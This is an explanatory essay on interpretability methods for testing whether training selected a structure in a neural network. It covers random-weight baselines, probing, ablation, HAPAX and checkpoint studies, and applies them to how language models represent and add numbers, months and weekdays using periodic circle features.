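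The starting weights therefore influence what training selects. In another experiment by Hermann and Lampinen, a small network relied more on an easy feature that predicted the label 80% of the time than on a harder one that predicted it 90% of the time. The easy feature was also easier to decode before training. So a structure that is present by accident at the start can become the one that training strengthens and keeps. The baseline would correctly show that training didn't create the structure, but that wouldn't mean training never selected it.

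Probes can also reach similar accuracy on networks that differ. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo with an untrained network, which fed ELMo's trained word vectors into recurrent layers with random weights. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy in the untrained network and 96.6% in ELMo's second layer. But the probe's selectivity was 20.6 points on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, so its success with ELMo probably depended less on memorising individual words. The term "untrained" also needs specifying, since this network's word vectors were trained.

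More recent work has applied the random-weights baseline to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each of a network's activations as a combination of a few features. Automated pipelines then describe each feature in words and score the description. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that these scores were often similar for trained language models and for the same models with random weights. A feature labelled "large numbers" may therefore not result from training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely include a random baseline.

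### Ablation and activation editing

Researchers test whether a network uses a structure by removing or altering it and seeing how the predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a version of this that starts from a probe. They fit a linear classifier to the activations, which picks out directions that carry information about a property. For a direction w of length one, they delete the part of each activation vector h that lies along it:

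h′ = h − (w·h)w

They then fit a new classifier to what remains, delete again, and repeat until no linear classifier does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they pass the altered activations to the rest of the network. Deleting any direction may hurt the network's performance, so they also delete the same number of random directions for comparison.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words. BERT filled in 57.0% of hidden words correctly. Deleting information about 12 broad parts of speech lowered this to 33.3%, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. A probe could also easily read where phrases begin, with 85.5% accuracy against 59.3% for guessing. Deleting this information lowered BERT's accuracy only from 57.7% to 56.9%, so BERT evidently made much less use of it in its last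 layer.

When BERT could see the word it was predicting, deleting information about where phrases begin from its last layer raised accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Elazar and colleagues conclude from this that the information is unimportant at that layer. The version with hidden words is more relevant to selection, because it is closer to BERT's training task. In that version, the deletion reduced accuracy slightly more than deleting random directions did, which left accuracy at 57.5%. Earlier layers also depended more on phrase boundaries than the last layer did, so a structure that seems unused in one layer may have been used in an earlier one.

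The deletions can be very destructive. To remove information about 45 finer parts of speech, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 675 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random cut accuracy from 57.0% to 24.7%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) argues that the procedure also removes unrelated information, and recommends two alternatives. Mean projection deletes one direction per category, calculated from the category's average activations. LEACE provably removes all the linear information about a property. Neither is sure to remove information that the network encodes nonlinearly. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, later layers recovered most of it, and probe accuracy in those layers was only 6 to 13 points below normal.

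Redundancy can also make a structure look unused. Transformers use components called attention heads to fetch information from other positions in the text. Some, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind that copies whole words rather than single tokens. When they disabled the token-copying heads, the models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied verbatim. An experimenter who checked only whether the meaning survived might have concluded that the disabled heads did nothing. Copying nonsense strings is a better test because they have no meaning to paraphrase.

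Ablation can also mislead in the opposite way. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, point out that removing a part may harm a network's performance even if the network doesn't rely on that part. For example, the part might cancel a useless signal from another part, so removing it lets the signal through. Ablation may also produce activations unlike any that occurred in training, which can themselves cause errors. Editing reduces this risk by replacing a value with one taken from another input, as Balcells and colleagues did when they swapped belief states between strings. It is also more specific, because the experimenter can predict how the output should change.

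All these interventions act on a trained network, so they test whether the network uses the structure now. If an intervention raises the loss on training data, that is also some evidence that training maintains the structure, but not that training produced it.

### Removing the benefit

Researchers test whether a supposed benefit explains why a structure formed by training a second network under conditions where the structure wouldn't provide that benefit. If the structure forms just as strongly, the benefit wasn't needed to produce it, but if it doesn't form, the benefit probably explains it, as long as nothing else relevant changed.

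Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did this for induction heads in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a language model with about a billion weights, but left a token out of the loss if it and the token before it had already appeared as a pair in the text. For example, if "Ada Lovelace" appeared twice, the model's prediction of the second "Lovelace" did not count toward the loss. This rule, which they call HAPAX, excluded 31.7% of the training tokens.

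After 5,000 training steps, the HAPAX model continued repeated random strings with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. A model that skipped the same number of tokens at random positions scored 93.5%, so having less to learn from didn't cause the failure. The HAPAX model also developed fewer and weaker induction heads. This is good evidence that induction heads form in normal training because copying lowers the loss.

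The experiment also tested a suggestion by other researchers that the sudden appearance of induction heads enables many kinds of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues tried 34 tasks in which the model can't simply copy the answer, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries paired with their capitals. Average accuracy was 19.5% for the HAPAX model and 20.6% for the normal one. When no example in the prompt shared the correct answer, the HAPAX model did better, scoring 22.1% against 15.1%. Strong induction heads therefore don't seem necessary for these tasks. The main comparison used one random seed for each condition, although a pair of larger models showed similar trends.

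HAPAX removes the benefit of copying, but it also often penalizes copying. Suppose "Ada" has appeared before and the model now has to predict the next token. The rule skips the prediction if the earlier continuation is correct, so whenever the prediction counts, the earlier continuation is wrong. Copying it therefore never lowers the loss and often raises it. Şahin and colleagues notice that the model increasingly avoids repeating natural text. A more neutral rule would skip every prediction that follows a token seen earlier, whatever comes next, but in a long text this would exclude most common words.

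*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes a way to remove the benefit without penalising copying. These models have a separate component for copying from the context, so the attention heads no longer have to handle repetition in the training text. On strings of 128 tokens, the main network had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and the complete model copied better. This supports the conclusion from HAPAX and shows that whether a structure is worth forming depends on the network's other components.

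Changing the data can work in the same way. To test a number line, for example, an experimenter could shuffle all the numerals in the training text, so that each keeps its frequency but loses its usual context. If the network still arranged numerals in order, frequency would be a likely explanation. If the experimenter shuffled them only late in training and an existing number line then decayed, that would suggest the usual contexts had been maintaining it. A surviving line would be harder to interpret, since a useless structure can persist when nothing degrades it.

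Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace origins at a finer scale. They ask why a transformer computes information at one position that doesn't help to predict the next token there. They divide the gradient for an activation at a given position and layer into three parts:

∇L = ∇L(direct) + ∇L(pre-cached) + ∇L(shared)

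The direct part comes from the activation's effect on the prediction of the next token. The pre-cached part comes from its effect on later predictions, since later positions can attend to it. The shared part comes from everything that doesn't pass through the activation. The shared part matters because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at one position will also happen at positions where it doesn't help. The feature it produces there is a by-product, although training selected the computation for its effect elsewhere.

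To measure each part's influence, Rofin and colleagues train a network, fit a probe for a feature, and repeat the training with the same seed and data order. At every step they calculate how far each part of the gradient moves the activations towards the feature's final form. They applied this to a transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello, and compared squares that affected which moves were legal next with squares that didn't. Their 95% confidence intervals, in arbitrary units, were:

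| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Pre-cached | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Shared | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |
| All combined | 12.1 to 19.1 | 4.4 to 10.1 |

The network seems to represent squares that are irrelevant to the current prediction mostly because it uses the same weights when those squares matter, and partly because later predictions draw on them. The combined influence is weaker for these squares than for relevant ones, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues found that Othello models tend to confuse boards with the same legal moves.

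The method separates positions better than it separates features. The direct part includes every effect of the activation on the prediction of the next token, including effects that don't involve the feature in question. If training changes one feature because it is useful and another changes with it, the method can attribute both changes to the direct part.

### Following a structure through training

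In the essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra argues that researchers should study how structures develop as well as what they do in a finished network. Her first example is that Europeans once believed a bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest and fed the chick out of Christian hospitality. Without knowing how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved, they had difficulty seeing that the host was being tricked. Saphra compares explanations based only on finished networks to stories such as "How the Leopard Got His Spots", which explain a trait plausibly without reference to its history.

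Her other biological examples illustrate what such explanations can miss. A structure may have lost its function, like the human tailbone. It may depend on something that developed earlier, as a complex eye depends on sensitivity to light. It may compete with another structure, as an animal with a keen sense of smell may come to rely less on sight. Or it may be a side effect, like the junk DNA that makes up most of our genome.

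Saphra applies the argument to claims that language models represent grammar. In some models, words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure have similar representations. But pairs like "football match" are grammatically linked and also often occur together, so the similarity might reflect co-occurrence alone. She thinks the way some models learn makes the grammatical explanation more convincing. They learn local relations first, and learn longer ones more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases.

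An example from her own research shows how examining only the finished network can mislead. Her colleagues trained text classifiers with different random seeds and found that the classifiers fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training runs became trapped in separate regions, but one cluster might have consisted of slower runs that would eventually join the other. They needed checkpoints, copies of a network saved at different stages of training, to show that some runs stayed trapped while others escaped.

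Checkpoints can also show a structure declining. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) examines the attention heads that most favour copied answers in the language model OLMo-2-7B, selected afresh at each checkpoint. Their direct contribution peaked at 0.71 nats (the unit of loss in natural logarithms) after 9 billion training tokens and had fallen below 0.10 by 336 billion. This resembles the history of a vestigial structure, but the figures show the decline of this kind of contribution, not of any particular set of heads.

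Watching a model develop shows the order of events but not their causes, and Saphra says that causal claims require interventions. Biologists who study antibiotic resistance expose bacteria to antibiotics rather than waiting for a natural experiment. With Chen and colleagues, she intervened in BERT's training in a similar way. Some of BERT's attention heads focus on grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object, a pattern the team call syntactic attention structure. This structure appeared abruptly during a steep fall in the loss between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, and the model's performance on a grammar test improved sharply soon afterwards.

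They then trained other copies with an extra term in the loss:

L = L(prediction) + λ Σ γ(i, j)

Here γ is the strongest attention between two grammatically linked words i and j, and the sum covers all such pairs in the text. A positive λ penalises this attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it. The grammar test asks which of two sentences is acceptable, so guessing would score 0.50. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

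| Treatment of syntactic attention | Prediction loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training worsened both prediction and grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar, but the model's grammar score of 0.67 was well above chance, so it found other ways to handle some complex grammar. Promoting the structure helped early in training and hurt later. Suppressing it briefly at the start slightly improved the loss, although the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues suggest that brief suppression let the model learn other useful patterns before syntactic attention could displace them. When suppression lasted past about 6,000 steps, the abrupt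 rise in syntactic attention never happened, even after the penalty ended, so whether a finished network has a structure can depend on what it learned first.

This experiment suppresses a structure to test whether the structure lowers the loss. HAPAX removes a structure's benefit to test whether that benefit explains why the structure forms. A strong case for selection needs both tests, because a by-product of the architecture might happen to be useful, and suppressing it would then also raise the loss.

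The penalty may also be too broad. It discourages BERT from attending to grammatically linked words for any reason, including that they often occur together, as "football" and "match" do. The worse loss therefore shows that attention to these words was useful, but less clearly that it was useful because of their grammatical relation. Penalising attention to equally close and equally associated words with no grammatical link would help to separate the effect of grammar from those of distance and association.

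### Repeating the training

A structure that appears in only one training run may be an accident. Researchers therefore repeat training with different random seeds, and sometimes with different architectures, to see which structures recur. Chen and colleagues found that syntactic attention emerged in the same brief period with every seed, so it was not an accident of the starting weights.

A structure that appears reliably isn't necessarily useful, though. Hermann and Lampinen measured how differently each network responded to every pair of images, then correlated these measurements between networks. Two networks trained to recognise shape had a correlation of 0.62, as did two untrained networks with different random weights. Since the untrained networks had never reduced any loss, their agreement must have come from the architecture and the images. Two networks trained on the same texture-recognition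 task had a correlation of only 0.41. Agreement may therefore depend more on how easy a feature is to extract than on how much it lowers the loss.

Comparing different architectures reduces the influence of any one design, but the networks may still share training data. If smaller numbers are more common in that data, the networks might all order numerals by frequency, and so roughly by size, without using that order to compare quantities. Retraining them on data with different number frequencies would be a better test than adding another architecture.

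Differences between runs are also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues found no correlation across seeds between the amount of syntactic attention and the models' abilities. The structure may not be useful, or models may need only a certain amount of it, which every run exceeded. Their suppression experiment supports the second explanation, because it reduced syntactic attention to a much lower level than ordinary variation between seeds did. Similarly, a structure that appears in only some runs may be one of several good solutions, and training may have selected different solutions in different runs.

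On its own, each test supports only part of a claim of selection:

| Test | Presence | Present use | Origin | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, with controls | Yes | No | No | No |
| Untrained baseline | Relative to random weights | No | Whether the structure predates training | No |
| Ablation and editing | Assumed | Yes, but redundancy can hide it | No | Suggestive, if training loss rises |
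| Removing the benefit from the start | Needs a probe or similar measure | No | Yes, for that benefit | No |
| Removing the benefit late in training | Needs a probe or similar measure | No | No | Yes, if the structure then decays |
| Following checkpoints | Yes, at each stage | Only with ablation | Order of events, not cause | Persistence, not cause |
| Suppressing the structure as it forms | Needs a probe or similar measure | No | Whether it lowers the loss, not why it forms | No |
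| Repeating across seeds and architectures | How reliably it appears | No | Rules out an accident of one run | No |

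## What number structure do language models acquire, and do they use it?

A language model starts training with no information about what its numerals mean. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 999, and each token starts with a random embedding, so nothing marks 42 as larger than 41 or as containing a 4. If the trained embeddings put 42 next to 41, the model must have learned that arrangement during training. Researchers have recovered the sizes of numbers, their digits and their positions on circles from trained models. They have also edited these structures in the middle of a calculation to see whether the answer changes.

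### Magnitude

The earliest studies looked for representations of a number's size. Wallace and colleagues probed embeddings for it in 2019, and Zhu and colleagues later trained probes to predict the logarithms of numbers from the hidden layers of language models. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios span equal distances, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* that the outputs of Zhu's probes correlated with the true values but were seldom exact.

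It is less clear that the models themselves compress large numbers in this way. Zhu and colleagues chose the logarithm as the target. Kadlčík and colleagues tried linear and logarithmic probes on embeddings, and both did worse than a probe built from waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a possible sign of compression in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. The distance between its activations for two numbers below 100 grew more slowly than the difference between the numbers. But the same would happen if the model represented numbers as points on circles, because two points on a circle are never further apart than its diameter.

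GPT-J orders numbers by size. The projection of its early activations onto one direction increases almost linearly as the number goes from 0 to 99. When Kantamneni and Tegmark included numbers up to 360, they found a sharp break at 100, so the representation seems to depend on the number of digits as well as the number's size.

Even below 100, the line is too imprecise for arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's activations with an R² of 0.997, then added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, the result was closest to the correct number less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself answered correctly more than 80% of the time.

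### Digits

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts with the mistakes language models make in addition. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833. Language models are more likely to get the hundreds or tens digit wrong, answering 633 or 823, than to miss narrowly with 831 or 834. A model that added positions on a number line would tend to miss narrowly. When Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of its wrong answers differed from the correct sum by a multiple of 10 or 100.

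They also asked it which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in a single digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. If the model represented numbers only by their position on a number line, 121 and 821 would be much easier to tell apart than 121 and 128. It therefore seems to treat numerals partly as strings of digits and not only as quantities, even though each of these numbers is a single token, so the model doesn't receive the digits separately.

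Levy and Geva then fitted a separate probe for each digit of a number. Each probe mapped an activation to a point on a circle with ten evenly spaced positions, one for each value from 0 to 9. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. On average over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, an open model that has one token per digit. Accuracy was 20% or less in most other bases, and less than 1% with a single circle of 2,000 positions.

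These probes could succeed even if the model didn't store each digit separately. Suppose the model represents numbers as evenly spaced points on a circle of period 100, so that 17 lies at 17/100 of a turn. The numbers from 10 to 19 then occupy one arc, and those from 20 to 29 the next. A probe could read the tens digit from the arc if the points were placed precisely enough.

### Circles and the helix

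Smooth circles of this kind are Fourier features. Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that a version of the language model GPT-2 that had received further training depended on them for addition. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from an AI research company, uses the number 17 to explain how several circles can represent one number. On a circle of period T, 17 lies at an angle of 360° × 17/T, less any full turns:

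| Period | Residue of 17 | Angle | Coordinates (cos, sin) | Angle between 17 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | (−1, 0) | 180° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 72° |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | 36° |
| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | (0.48, 0.88) | 3.6° |

The circle of period 100 alone gives every number below 100 its own place. Goodfire calls it an open question why there are other circles too, but suspects that large circles are imprecise. If a later layer can read each angle only to within 5°, it can't distinguish 17 from 16 or 18 on the circle of period 100. It can still read the last digit, 7, on the circle of period 10, and the two readings together leave only 17. Levy and Geva explain the use of digits similarly. A 1% error turns 120 into 121 on a number line, but it is too small to turn one digit into another when each is represented separately.

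Kantamneni and Tegmark combine the circles with a line. They model the activation for a number a as

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine numbers, the number a followed by its eight coordinates in the table. For 17 it is [17, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, 0.48, 0.88]. C is a matrix, fitted by regression, that assigns each of the nine numbers a direction in the model's activations. A line and one circle would make a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark combine one line with four circles and call the result a generalized helix.

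They chose periods 2, 5 and 10 because these stood out when they broke GPT-J's activations down into waves. They chose 100 partly for the same reason and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The method is sensitive to details. For example, period 2 stood out when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361. The helix would not fit just any data, though. When they fitted it to numbers in a shuffled order, inserting the result into the model no longer helped it to add.

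### Agreement between models

Kadlčík and colleagues tested whether a probe could identify numbers from their embeddings in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model has only one embedding per number, so the probe was tested on numbers left out of its training data. It matched each embedding against patterns of sines and cosines, one for each number from 0 to 999. Accuracy was near perfect for almost all the models, and it fell to zero when the researchers shuffled the embeddings.

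The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose number embeddings show little of the wave pattern. The probe did poorly on them, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Accurate addition evidently doesn't require wave-like embeddings, although the model might create waves in later layers. The probe would have missed these because it was applied only to the embeddings.

Kadlčík and colleagues also looked for a link between poor embeddings and wrong answers. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Of these, only 4 could occur in the addition test, where it was in about 0.4% of the problems but 4.6% of the errors. In the subtraction test, the misread numbers were in about 0.6% of the problems and 0.4% of the errors, so there was no such link. They then adjusted the four embeddings until the probe read them correctly. The error rate on problems involving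 these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. They call the scale of this experiment anecdotal.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the same three families more directly. They measured how similar each number's embedding was to every other number's within each model, then checked whether pairs of models agreed. Agreement was consistently higher for numbers than for 1,000 other tokens that the models shared. The models also had the same 63 strongest wave frequencies. This perfect match is less impressive because the researchers chose 63 as the largest set on which all the models agreed, but other tokens showed no such agreement.

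They describe the representations as broadly interchangeable. The evidence for this is strongest between layers of the same model. A probe fitted to one middle layer usually worked on the others, and a probe fitted to every layer except one middle layer read that layer with close to 100% accuracy. The evidence between model families is weaker. Their embeddings have similar patterns, but this doesn't show that one model could work with another's embeddings.

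These results also hold outside arithmetic prompts. Štefánik and colleagues took numbers from ordinary text about subjects such as cooking and medicine, and in most cases their probes identified more than 90% of them. Probes fitted to ordinary text also worked on arithmetic templates, but probes fitted to the templates worked much less well on ordinary text. For numbers that span several tokens, a probe could also recover the preceding piece from the activation at the last token with 99% accuracy, though accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens.

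The models are all transformers with one token for each number up to 999, and they learn from similar kinds of text, so the waves could still be a by-product of these shared features. Experiments that alter the waves are a better test of whether the models use them.

### The Clock method

Numbers represented as angles on circles can be added by rotation. On the circle of period 10, 17 is at 252°, and adding 26 rotates it by another 216°. The total is 468°, or 108° after a full turn, which is the angle of 3. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 61.2° and 93.6°, and their sum of 154.8° is the angle of 43. The circles of periods 2 and 5 give residues of 1 and 3, which also fit 43. Carrying the ten doesn't require a separate step, because the angle on the period-100 circle already includes it.

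This is the Clock method, which Nanda and colleagues first described in small networks trained only on modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J uses it in four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices, each at its own token.
2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last token of the prompt.
3. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18, which process each token's activations separately, combine the two into a helix for a + b.
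4. The feed-forward parts of layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, use this helix to raise the scores of the tokens for the right answer.

To test the first step, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced its activation at that number with the helix for the right one and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The score here is the logit, which the model turns into a probability. They compared the helix with other ways of summarising the activation, and the best result in any layer was:

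| What they inserted for the right number | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The full activation | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix therefore preserves most of what GPT-J needs for addition, and nearly all of this comes from the circles. Removing the helix's directions from the activations harmed addition about as much as removing the activations entirely. The nine directions along which the activations vary most are a demanding comparison, because they capture as much of the variation as any nine numbers can, whatever its source.

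For the later steps, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for a + b described the last token's activations well. In some layers, the helix restored the right answer better than the 27 directions in which the activations varied most. Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of them mainly carried a and b, five mainly carried the sum, and four carried both. The model still solved 80% of the sums when the researchers held all but about 1% of its neurons at their average values. The inputs to these few neurons were periodic, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

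GPT-J's mistakes also suggest that it represents numbers on circles. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the units digits added up to 10 or more, which is evidence against a failure to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the errors arise when the model converts the helix into an answer. If the correct answer is 43, the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 favour 33 and 53 just as much, so only the largest circle and the line can separate them.

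The central operation is missing from this account. To rotate one point by the angle of another, a network could use the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find these products in the model. They also found that the helix for a + b explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, even though Llama solved 98.0% of the sums and GPT-J only 80.5%. And the helix isn't all that GPT-J uses for numbers. For dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, inserting the helix worked less well than inserting the nine directions with the most variation.

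Levy and Geva's attempt to edit single digits had mixed results too. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and flipped one digit's position to the opposite side of its circle, which should change 375 to 325. This gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a number close to it in about half. An equivalent edit along a number line gave the intended number less than 1% of the time. The circles affect the answer, but the model must have other information that conflicts with the edit. One source could be a separate circle of period 2, which distinguishes odd numbers from even ones. Flipping the last digit of 17 should give 12, but if the period-2 circle still indicates an odd number, the model may be more likely to answer 11 or 13.

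### One module for sums, months and weekdays

Language models also represent months and weekdays on circles, in calendar order. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by turning half way round the circle of months.

The model's accuracy gives a first hint that it adds month numbers rather than rotating round a circle of months. It answered every question about months correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of them when the answer fell in the following year or later. Rotation would treat June to September and November to February alike, since both are moves of three months. Adding numbers takes an extra step for November to February, because 11 + 3 gives 14, which must then be reduced to 2.

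To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues searched for small sets of directions that represented the starting month, the number of months to add, or the answer. They tested each set by swapping its contents between two prompts. For example, if the starting month is copied from a prompt about October into "two months after April", the model should answer December. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, such swaps worked at least 93% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Immediately after it, swapping the inputs worked much less well, but swapping the answer worked. The same layer also computed ordinary sums, although there the two inputs were harder to separate. The calculation happens at the last token, where the circle of months or weekdays didn't reliably appear until layers 22 to 25.

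They then moved the intermediate result between tasks. When they inserted the result from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition prompt, the model tended to output 14 or, oddly, 114. It gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 in more than 60% of cases, and never a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but inserting them produced different numbers. When they inserted the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered February. These edits use activations from real prompts at their natural strength, so they are the best evidence that the tasks share an intermediate number.

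Much of the work depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues set them to zero, and separately set all the layer's other neurons to zero. Accuracy was:

| Task | Intact | 28 neurons zeroed | All others in the layer zeroed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months, adding 1 to 12 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
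| Weekdays, adding 1 to 7 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours, adding 1 to 24 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The comparison with all the other neurons shows that not all damage to the layer has this effect. But accuracy stayed well above chance without the 28 neurons, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group adds on its own circle. For 6 + 8, the sum is 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10, and the larger circles distinguish 14 from 4 or 24. No group has a period of 12 or 7. Each neuron multiplies two readings of its input. On the questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that mainly reflects the starting time and another that mainly reflects the number of hours to add. The identity for adding angles requires products of this kind, although Feucht and colleagues don't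 show that the neurons follow it exactly.

They also tried to control the answer through the circles alone. They fitted probes to ordinary sums, then used the probes' directions to turn the circles in questions about months, weekdays and hours towards a different sum. On average the model gave the month, day or hour that matched the new sum, but the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. Even then, the edit worked for some prompts and largely failed for others, such as "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues conclude that the circles may not be enough to override what later layers compute, and Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". This experiment is weaker evidence than the swaps between prompts because the changes were so far from natural.

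The evidence is weaker for weekdays than for months, because it isn't clear which number the model assigns to each day. Feucht and colleagues had to count Monday as 5 to make sense of the swaps, but the steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They acknowledge that they don't understand the numbering. All of this evidence comes from one model, and nobody has shown how it converts 14 to February.

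### Algorithm or heuristics?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models have no definite algorithm for arithmetic. In their account, particular neurons implement many separate heuristics, each favouring certain answers under certain conditions. For example, one neuron in layer 30 most strongly promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05", and they classify it partly as a heuristic for results between 4 and 6.

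Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 4 looks like a heuristic on its own. But if other neurons cover the remaining digits, and together they represent the correct position on a circle for any pair of inputs, they implement addition modulo 10. A neuron for results between 4 and 6 is harder to describe this way because it isn't periodic. It might still help convert a finished sum into an answer, and a neuron in layer 30 comes late enough to do that. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that the Clock may be one of several methods working together, especially in Llama.

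Damaging the model could help decide between the two accounts. Removing a heuristic should harm only the sums it covers, whereas removing a circle should make all answers less precise in the same way. Feucht and colleagues zeroed the two neurons with period 2, one of which fires for odd sums and the other for even sums. In questions about months, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, as expected if these neurons supply the circle that distinguishes odd from even.

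In Llama 3.1 8B, at least, adding numbers, months, weekdays and hours depends on the same small group of neurons. This also counts against a suggestion by Kumar and colleagues, who inferred from GPT-3's mistakes that it had separate mechanisms for adding different kinds of things.

### Is the reuse co-option?

The module seems to have formed for ordinary addition and later been co-opted for months and weekdays. Its periods of 2, 5 and 10 suit decimal numbers, while a mechanism formed to add months would more naturally have a period of 12. Of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified for addition, 16 met the same criterion for months and 15 for weekdays, and neither task had neurons of its own.

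But Feucht and colleagues examined only the finished model, and other training histories could have led to the same result. Training might have improved predictions about sums, dates and times together. The module would then have been selected for adding small whole numbers of any kind, and months would be part of its original use. Or training may never have rewarded the model for calculating with months. If the model had learned from dates that August is the eighth month, and had separately learned to add, it might be able to combine the two when asked. Goodfire attributes the sharing to training, arguing that a network with limited weights benefits from using the same ones for related tasks. This is plausible, but Goodfire doesn't test it.

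Checkpoints saved during training would show which use came first. Researchers could look for a shared module in an open model such as OLMo 2 7B, then repeat the swaps between sums and months at each checkpoint. If co-option occurred, there should be a period when the module already adds numbers but the model doesn't yet use it to answer questions about months. If both uses appeared together, that would favour the explanation that the module had a single broad benefit.

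To find out why the module formed, researchers could adapt the HAPAX method. They would train two copies of the model, leaving the results of sums out of the loss for one and the results of date and time calculations out for the other. If the module formed only in the second copy, its benefit for sums would explain its origin. To test whether sums also maintain the module, researchers could leave out their results only late in training. If the module then survived only in models still trained on date and time calculations, its benefit for those calculations would have become a reason it persists.

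## How much of this structure is already in the statistics of text?

Llama 3.1 8B represents the months on a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it doesn't add them by moving around the circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) also found the circle in word embeddings, which are much simpler models with no layers that could add anything. They derived the circle from how often words appear near each other in text.

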